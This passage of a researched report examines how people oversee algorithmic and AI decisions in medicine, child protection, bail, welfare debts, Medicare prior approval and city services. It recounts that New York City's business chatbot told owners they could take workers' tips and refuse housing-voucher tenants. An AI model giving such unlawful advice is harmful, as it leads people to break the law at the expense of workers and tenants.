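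|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | about 30,000 |

Even if none of the first 500 patients came to harm, the true risk of harm could be as high as about 0.6%, or 1 in 170, at 95% confidence. If physicians then reviewed one prescription in ten, the AI would have to treat 30,000 more patients before they had reviewed 3,000 prescriptions.

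These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harm. But a physician who approves a prescription sees it before any reaction can occur, and a later check of the file finds a reaction only if someone recorded it. Contacting patients some weeks later would therefore detect harms that reviewing prescriptions cannot. Updating the AI also makes results from earlier patients less informative about its current behaviour.

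The limit to skin treatments probably protects patients from rare harms more than the physicians' review does, because it restricts how much damage a single error can do. The renewal pilot covers far more drugs, and a fault may affect only one of them. Five hundred renewals spread evenly over 200 drugs would include only two or three of each, so the total number of safe renewals would be little evidence of how safely any particular drug is renewed.

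Neither kind of review shows whether doctors would have prescribed better. That requires comparing doctors with the AI, for example by randomly assigning some patients to a doctor and the rest to the AI, then following both groups.

### What happens to doctors' skills

All these arrangements rely on doctors who can work without the AI, at least when it fails. The best-known evidence that routine use may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps.

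Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so lack of training does not explain the fall.

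However, the study was observational, and the centres performed more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI) than in the first (795). Busier doctors may have had less time or energy for each patient. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the AI's signal, and so searched less actively without it. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of procedures. Regular sessions without AI might reverse such a habit quickly, whereas lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to have such sessions or not, and then tested everyone without AI, could help distinguish the two explanations.

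The arrangements probably differ in how much practice they give doctors. Anna's family doctor still has to make a diagnosis if the AI's opinion comes second, but may do less of the reasoning if it comes first. When AI sorts mammograms, radiologists still do full readings, but a department that needs 44% fewer readings may give each radiologist fewer, or train fewer radiologists. When an AI prescribes alone, junior doctors lose the routine cases they usually learn from. They may never acquire the skill, and a study that compares doctors before and after the AI is introduced would not detect this.

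### Oversight after launch

A hospital has to keep checking whichever arrangement it chooses, because patients, equipment and doctors' habits change. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch.

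Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. None of the 12 studies describes continuing oversight, but a hospital may monitor a system without reporting this in a research paper, and individual doctors may still check its outputs. However, if researchers considered continuing oversight central to safety, at least some of the studies would probably describe it.

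Evidence from England's National Health Service is consistent with this. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a checklist to two AI deployments. At launch, preparation for procurement and data governance was relatively complete, but plans for monitoring the system and rules for when to stop it were less complete. Two deployments are too few to represent the whole health service, and the researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would give the same ratings.

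The right kind of monitoring depends on the arrangement. When the AI offers an opinion, a hospital can record the doctor's answer before and after seeing it, and compare both with the eventual diagnosis. When the AI sorts patients, the hospital has to track those with low scores, because they are the ones who miss out on attention if the AI is wrong. When the AI acts alone, the hospital needs reports from patients as well as a sample of files. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight should be proportionate to risk. An audit afterwards may be enough for administrative work, but decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls before they take effect.

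### Who should make the decision?

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that doctors should remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that clinical trials often study people unlike that patient. A good doctor will sometimes depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation."

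They also argue that accountability changes how people decide. A doctor who will see Anna again has reason to consider what happens if the treatment goes badly, whereas the AI has nothing to lose. In their view, a doctor who signs off on a decision without reasoning about it does not really own it.

The opposing argument is that a doctor with the last word can make the results worse when the AI is stronger than the doctor. Everett and colleagues began their trial because an earlier study had found that physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for separate roles for radiologists and AI, instead of having both work on every case.

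Separating diagnosis from treatment resolves much of this dispute. Suppose Anna's breathlessness comes from an irregular heartbeat that raises her risk of a stroke. Whether she has this condition is a factual question, and her doctor should be reluctant to overrule an AI that has proved more accurate on such questions in similar patients. Whether she should take a blood thinner depends partly on how she weighs a stroke against serious bleeding, even if an AI can estimate both risks better than her doctor can.

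The separation is not complete. Everett and colleagues also graded doctors' proposed next steps, and doctors did better with AI on those too. But graders judged these steps against written cases, with no patient who could object to a plan. The result supports using AI to suggest tests more than it supports letting AI choose Anna's treatment. Rodman is an author of that trial, so his position does not depend on doubting what AI can do.

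Parsons and Rodman's claim about accountability is plausible, since doctors may be more careful when they know they will have to answer for the result. But fear of blame can also lead them to order tests that a patient does not need. And if the decision depends mainly on Anna's values, she has the strongest claim to make it. The doctor's job is then to make sure she understands the options, add facts that the AI lacked, and take responsibility for carrying out the plan.

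For factual questions, a reasonable rule would let a doctor overrule a demonstrably better system based on specific information the system did not have, such as a symptom Anna mentioned at the door. A doctor who disagrees without such information could ask a second doctor to review the case. This takes time, but it would be manageable for a hospital if disagreements are rare, and it would produce a record of whether the doctor or the system tends to be right.

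### Who answers for an error?

Suppose Anna's radiologist sees a suspicious shadow but withdraws the finding after the AI finds nothing abnormal, and the shadow turns out to be cancer. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* discusses a similar case under Japanese law. Guidance from Japan's health ministry in 2018 treats AI as a tool that assists physicians, who bear final responsibility for the diagnosis. The article questions whether this is still adequate now that AI has more influence on doctors' decisions.

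The rule is simple for patients and courts, and it gives doctors a reason to check the AI's output. But it can make one person answer for a failure that others caused. The developer may have known that the AI missed certain cancers, or the hospital may have allowed too little time for a second look. Rules like this also expose doctors to blame whether they follow the AI or override it. Because ignoring a correct warning leaves a record, radiologists may defer to the AI even when their own judgement is better.

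In November, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on a brief in which the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing liability, but the principle is sound because each party controls something the others do not. The developer can test and repair the system, the hospital decides on staffing and monitoring, and the doctor knows the patient.

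Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, divides responsibility into legal liability, professional accountability, the governance of institutions and oversight by regulators. Anna's radiologist might have a professional duty to give her an honest explanation without being the one who should compensate her. Agyei calls it an "accountability vacuum" when relevant laws exist but nobody has clearly assigned these responsibilities or put them into practice. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* gives an example in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

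It is hard to establish whether a doctor could have caught an error. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, readers working with the AI missed cancers that they had been able to find without it. An expert witness who later looks at such an image, knowing where the cancer is, may well conclude that the radiologist was careless.

A fairer test would give several comparable doctors the case mixed in with ordinary ones, with the same AI output and time limit, and without telling them the outcome. If most caught the error, it would be reasonable to ask why Anna's radiologist did not. If most missed it, the hospital and the developer should bear more of the responsibility, because they chose a process in which an ordinary competent doctor would probably fail.

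This reasoning applies even more clearly when the AI acts alone. If Anna is the 600th patient in Utah's acne pilot and her prescription is not in the weekly sample, no physician has made or reviewed the decision. A reviewing physician might still be at fault for overlooking a pattern in earlier samples, but responsibility for her prescription should lie with the organisations that chose to let the AI issue it.

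## What do public officials do with an algorithm's advice?

Public officials often overrule an algorithm's advice, and whether this helps depends largely on what they know that the algorithm doesn't. In a child protection trial, social workers who could see a risk score appear to have protected children better, even though they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. In a study of bail decisions, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm they were overruling. When an Australian agency took officials out of most of the process, it wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

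### A risk score for reports of child abuse

Every weekday morning in a large Colorado county, three or four teams of about five social workers review the latest reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. One person reads out what the caller said while others look up the family's history, and the team members must all agree on whether to send an investigator. They investigate about 30% of reports, and many of the families they don't investigate never learn that anyone reported them.

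In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested what happens when these teams can also see a risk score. For 17 months from November 2020, they randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in total, to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden from them. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by how likely the authorities are to remove them from home within two years. That likelihood is 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. The model relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services, which workers could look up themselves, and it does not use the new allegation. Teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

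Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records from across the state. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them.

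In the most striking result, the share of children with extremely high harm, the worst 1% on the index, fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. This comparison was not planned in advance either. But all six kinds of visit became less common, and when a fault stopped a team from seeing a score, children did about as well as those in the control group. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score helped, though it is poor evidence of the size of the benefit.

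### How the score may have helped

More investigations of children with high scores do not explain the result, because the rate of investigation hardly varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it. Teams that saw the score still seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. The children these teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards.

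Grimon and Mills suggest that the score freed the teams' attention. A team that gets a family's history as a single number can spend less effort piecing it together from old files and more on information the model lacks, such as the new allegation and what has changed at home. The teams' notes give this idea some support. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

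Word counts are indirect evidence of what people were thinking. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

Another part of the explanation may be that a visit is not always useful, even when the risk of harm is high. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have added little. Workers could also consider whether a visit would help, which the model does not predict.

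### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided whom to investigate. State law ruled this out, because some allegations require an investigation whatever the family's history, and others don't justify one even if the score is 20. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened in such a group. They ranked the children in the control group by score, assumed that the top 30% would be investigated, the same share that the workers investigated, and then worked out each child's outcome.

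| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Workers did not investigate | Assume a visit would have reduced harm by some amount | Use the actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm, since some of those children probably benefited from the visit. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of amounts. Unless a visit has an implausibly large benefit, teams with the score did slightly better than this generous estimate of the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Synergy is plausible here, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the score helped the workers.

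A second calculation tested whether the county should have made investigation compulsory above a certain score. When teams could not see the score, they declined to investigate some children with a score of 20 who later came to a lot of harm, about 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure for such children was only 0.1. A compulsory rule might have helped considerably before teams could see the score, but it would have added little afterwards.

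These results come from one county, whose population is 92% white, and only 170 children in the sample (less than 4%) were Black. Teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score, but the smallest group in the comparison had about 23 children. The estimated reductions in health gaps between groups of children are large but imprecise, so the trial can't settle whether officials with a score correct discrimination. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, though the researchers registered it in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the developers did not have.

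### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

The best evidence on overrides in public decisions is less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Bail judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. The law there required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime.

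An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and prior arrests and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

Simply counting what happened after each override would be misleading, because a judge may overrule the algorithm just to be more lenient. Such a judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests ("misconduct") even if they are excellent at telling defendants apart. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

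effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or get arrested. Suppose also that the figure would have been 14% if the judge had released the 80% with the lowest algorithm scores. The judge's discretion then raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

But the algorithm would have released some of the people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers addressed this by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned cases to judges at random within a given shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released nearly all of those below a given risk score. The researchers plotted defendants' misconduct rates against judges' release rates, then extended the line to 100% to estimate what would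 have happened if everyone below that score had gone free. They repeated this for different scores to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm's decisions would have led to at each release rate.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The 69% figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The paper's final version, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, again reports that 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

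The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious risks. However, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where the police look.

### What the better judges did

The difference between the better judges and the others seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, and treated the facts it used, such as prior convictions, in much the same way.

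The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They gave too little weight to aggravating factors noted by court staff, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. The better judges more often used conditions such as supervision or drug treatment. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race.

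The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

It would be hard to select better judges from their CVs. Years of experience, law degrees and political affiliation did not predict performance. The only significant link among the background characteristics tested was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A court could instead measure each judge's record, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half reasonably well. With enough cases per judge, the court could offer training to those who consistently did worse or limit their overrides.

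### When the advice provides cover

An official may also follow advice because it makes a decision easier to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's recommendation has less to fear if that person commits a crime.

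Elections may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This resembles selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, but here the pressures of the job provide another motive. So if an agency's staff start agreeing with an algorithm more often, the agency can't conclude that they trust it more or that their decisions have improved.

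### Advisers who know their students

College advisers have much more contact with the people they make decisions about. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of falling behind, and specially trained advisers decided what to do. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, those who received this intensive advising were more likely to have graduated after six years than those who received ordinary advising.

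*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed. Five advisers had recorded 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 interventions such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers looked for interventions that were still related to students' later results after accounting for all the information in the students' records that an algorithm could use. Such a relationship should appear if advisers use extra information to target their help.

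On this basis, about two in three interventions were plausibly targeted with information that an algorithm would not have had. In their comments, the advisers described such information, including money trouble, career goals and personal circumstances. But the test can't prove expertise, because an intervention that worked for everyone could produce the same relationship. The trial also doesn't show that discretion caused the higher graduation rates, since the whole programme differed from ordinary advising. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial with significant benefits.

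### Why the results differ

All these officials knew things that the algorithm did not, but the quality of that information differed.

| | Child protection | Bail | College advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | The new allegation | Mostly details in a written report | Conversations with the student |
| Who decides | About five people, unanimously | One judge | One adviser |
| Time | At least 15 minutes in a quarter of cases | Usually decided before a hearing of under five minutes | Repeated meetings over years |
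| What the model predicts | Removal from home | Missed court dates and new arrests | Academic risk |

The new allegation is central to whether a child is in danger now, so the social workers' extra information was very valuable. Bail judges had less information. They usually decided from the report before the defendant appeared by video from the jail, and typically asked no questions. A judge with so little time may be more likely to seize on a detail such as an out-of-state address.

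Group discussion may also help, because a colleague can point out that a recent shocking case is irrelevant to the current one. Grimon and Mills found no clear difference in children's health outcomes between larger and smaller teams, but they could not compare teams with people deciding alone.

How much officials can add to an algorithm's advice probably depends a great deal on what the algorithm predicts. The bail algorithm predicts the same outcomes that the law tells judges to prevent, so a judge can improve on it only by predicting better. Social workers care about whether a child is in danger and whether a visit would help. Their algorithm predicts removal from home, which is a rougher guide to those questions, so they have more to contribute than judges do. They might have less to contribute if the model were trained on a better label.

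Feedback seems to explain less. A judge who releases someone generally doesn't handle that person's next case, so the judge may repeat the same mistake for years. Advisers see the same students again and can learn from what happens to them. But social workers have little contact with most of the families they decide not to investigate, and they showed no sign of getting better at using the score during the trial. Feedback may help, but the Colorado teams apparently did well without much of it.

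These settings differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters most. A court could find out more by randomly assigning some cases to a panel of judges, or to a longer hearing, while everyone still saw the same recommendations.

### Robodebt and the missing official

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency stops using information its officials can gather. Before the scheme, a compliance officer who saw a mismatch between tax records and a welfare recipient's reported income would investigate, and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, software made the comparison and the recipient had to prove the result wrong.

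The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, explained why the comparison was unsound. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a total for the year. If recipients did not supply other evidence, the scheme spread that total evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives them A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so they seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, even though they reported their income correctly.

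This was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. An official could have spotted the error in minutes, but only with the payslips as well as the averaged figure.

The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. Tribunal members later ruled against debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal those rulings, but it corrected only the individual cases and did not change its general practice, which was a failure of systemic oversight.

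The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, when it conceded a test case. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions get a plain explanation and a clear route to review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit such systems.

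*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes a similar case in the United States. MiDAS, a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. It took nine years and a $20 million settlement to undo what a single administrative decision had started. Dedyaev argues that the crucial question is who pays for a false positive. In Michigan and Australia the claimants did, so the agencies could go on making errors for years at little immediate cost. If an agency had to keep paying benefits until an official confirmed a debt, it would have a stronger reason to check.

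### Paying companies to review Medicare requests

A current US pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) keeps a human reviewer but gives the companies handling requests for treatment a financial interest in refusing them. It applies to the traditional form of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in which doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. Since January 2026, the pilot has required patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington to have advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

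Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a human clinician must review each denial. But the companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, whereas Medicare's regular contractors only recover the cost of their reviews. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. A clinician may have the knowledge and power to approve a request, but the company running the process benefits from refusals. The will to intervene is therefore the most at risk of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

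The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the pilot, argues that its payment rules encourage accuracy. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, companies bear the cost of processing resubmitted requests and receive no payment for a refusal overturned on appeal. Low scores for quality also reduce their pay, but only by 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained the programme's records through a lawsuit.

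The appeal rule doesn't cover patients who give up on a treatment after the request for it is refused. According to the National Law Review, a doctor can resubmit the request, but can appeal only after providing the treatment without approval and then being refused payment. If the patient gives up, the company apparently keeps its share.

CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) also cites an earlier prior-approval scheme for routine ambulance trips, which did not lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is evidence that prior approval need not harm patients, but it is weaker evidence about WISeR, because WISeR covers treatments and pays its reviewers from the savings.

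In June, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that patients and doctors had described the pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages of records obtained by EFF show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take place within about two weeks. The survey came from a hospital association, whose members lose income when Medicare refuses to pay.

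CMS's own letters confirm serious administrative problems. In February it told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days. CMS had also learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. The companies that replied mainly blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether anyone lost care they needed.

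Figures on refusals are incomplete. EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them refused more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas received approval at first and 84% after a physician's review. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, so they were clearly doing more than signing off on them. But so many reversals also mean that the first stage caused a lot of needless delay. The figures don't show whether the remaining refusals were right.

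According to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, members of Congress complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data, and asked for figures on refusals, appeals and waiting times. These figures would help, but a high refusal rate could mean either that the companies are too strict or that doctors request many unnecessary procedures. To tell the difference, CMS could have independent clinicians review a random sample of approved and refused requests without seeing the companies' decisions. It could also publish how long the companies' clinicians spend on each refusal, and how often they reject the AI's advice.

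## How would a city manager work with AI systems?

A city manager's main work with AI is deciding which systems the city uses, where to set their thresholds, how many staff review their output and when to switch them off. In many US cities, an elected council appoints a manager to run the administration, while in others a mayor does much the same job. Managers rarely decide single cases. They mostly oversee whole systems, and they answer to the council for results across thousands of cases.

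Some of these decisions look technical but directly affect residents. Suppose a fraud model flags every benefit claim that scores above 70. If the manager lowers the threshold to 60, investigators will probably find more fraud, but more honest claimants will get letters and investigators will have less time for each case.

A manager may first have to find out which AI tools staff already use. In a MissionSquare Research Institute survey of 2,000 state and local government employees, 46% said they used AI at work, although only 17% used it daily. ICMA, the professional association for city and county managers, reports from its 2026 conference that staff often start using AI before their organisation has a policy.

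Local leaders seem most comfortable with modest uses of AI. For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages. The leaders were moderately comfortable with using AI to provide information, but much less comfortable with other uses. In Tyler Technologies' *AI at the Local Level*, 67% of 109 public-sector leaders named efficiency or automation as a top priority. Both surveys are small, and Tyler sells software to governments.

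### New York's business chatbot

Using AI only to provide information still carries risk. New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in 2023, gave advice that could have led them to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that when reporters tested it in 2024, it told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online, added disclaimers and promised improvements. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general.

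The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. The city put negative user feedback at about 2.25% of responses, while the auditors put it at 71%.

Both figures probably come from the same 50 negative ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The city's figure includes everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure covers only people who gave one. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong. The city also claimed over 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August when they divided by all the questions asked. The city could get a better measure by having staff who know the rules grade a random sample of answers and count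 unlawful advice separately from unhelpful refusals.

The city took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after reporters exposed its faults. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. If the city had decided in advance to suspend any topic on which the chatbot gave unlawful advice, it could have limited the harm within days.

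### Permits

The evidence on checking building plans is more encouraging. Between March and October 2025, Seattle tested CivCheck, software that looks for errors in construction permit applications before staff review them. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes two tests on small residential projects.

For the first, the vendor's employees ran 29 past applications through the software. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending these applications back. The software's checks covered 55 of those reasons, and it found 48 of the 55 (87%), or just over half of all 90. It also asked for a land survey in four cases where staff had waived the requirement. One of those projects was entirely inside an existing basement, so the steep slopes outside didn't matter.

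The second test covered 57 applications that were still under review. The software's verdicts matched the reviewers' final decisions in 91.7% of checks. In 6.4%, it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected. These misses could be a large share of the mistakes in the plans. For example, if one check in five needed a correction, the software would have missed about a third of the needed corrections.

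Seattle estimates that the median time to pass the first screening could fall from 54.5 days to 29 with the pilot's checks, or to 8 if the software could make every check. These projections assume that applicants fix every error the software finds, but no applicants used it in the pilot. The city's report recommends a voluntary trial limited to checking whether applications are complete. Staff would still review every application, so a missed error would cause delay but shouldn't lead directly to an unsafe building.

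Los Angeles County (2025) offers a similar service to residents rebuilding after wildfires, with results within ten business days. The software can't yet check structural, energy, mechanical, electrical or plumbing plans, according to a Los Angeles County presentation (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that Austin and Honolulu are also using AI to shorten permit waits, but the claims about its benefits come from the cities themselves.

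Software that adjusts traffic signals continuously leaves no time for anyone to approve each change, so a city manager has to set limits in advance, such as a minimum crossing time for pedestrians, and monitor delays and collisions. If software ranks restaurants for hygiene inspections, the manager can reserve some visits for randomly chosen restaurants to find out what the ranking misses.

### Ranking people when there are too few places

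When a city has too few housing places, even an accurate ranking leaves most of the people it ranks without one. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to allocate scarce places. Under strict ranking, the city serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places, and everyone within a category has the same chance of getting one.

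A group's overall chance of getting a place is the share of the group in each category multiplied by the chance of a place in that category, added up across all categories. Two groups can have different chances even if the rule ignores group membership, because their members may be spread differently across the categories.

Moon and Guha illustrate this with data on people in shelters in a large North American city. They suppose that the city ranks families above single adults and houses 5% of the shelter population. Refugee claimants are more likely to be in families, so 5.5% of them would get housing, compared with 4.4% of other people. The difference is only about 1 percentage point, but a refugee claimant's chance would be 26% higher. If the city instead reserved 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, the relative gap would fall to 13%.

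The relative gap can be much larger when a group is almost absent from the top category. Suppose 40% of one group and 1% of another get a place, so the first group's chance is 40 times as high. If a few more places raise both rates by 1 percentage point, the difference is still 39 points, but the first group's chance is only about 20 times as high. Under strict ranking, small changes in a tight budget can therefore change relative chances greatly. Weighted allocation keeps the ratio roughly constant until some category has enough places for all its members.

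A manager should report both measures to the council, because a small difference in percentage points can hide a large difference in people's chances. But a smaller gap isn't always fairer. The model covers a single round of allocation and doesn't measure need. If families are in more danger than single adults, reserving places for single adults takes those places from people who need them more. Whom to put first is a political choice, so the council should make it openly rather than leave it to the software's settings.

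### Rationing overrides

Caseworkers may know that someone further down the list would benefit more from a place, but they can't make an exception for everyone. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides.

In each period of the model, one place becomes available and two households need it. The default rule gives it to the worse-off household. The caseworker can override the rule if the other household would benefit more, and knows how large the gain would be. The best policy is to override when

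gain from overriding now ≥ expected value of saving the override for later

Suppose two weeks remain and the caseworker has one override left. Half the time the default is the best choice, so an override would gain nothing. The rest of the time, an override would gain 10 points on average. Saving the override for next week therefore gains 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it this week only if it would gain at least that much.

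The main result is that the best rate of overriding depends on how the gains are distributed across cases, not on how large they are overall. Doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting, so the decision stays the same. If a few cases offer enormous gains, such as getting someone out of immediate danger, caseworkers should save overrides for them. If most gains are similar, waiting achieves little and caseworkers should use overrides sooner.

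Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers had no scoring tool then, so the researchers estimated their usual decisions statistically and counted departures as overrides. When more people had recently left transitional housing, which is scarcer than emergency shelter, caseworkers were less likely to choose a shelter for a household that would usually have got transitional housing. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. These patterns fit the model, but caseworkers might simply have been responding to vacancies, and weekend staffing could explain the Monday increase.

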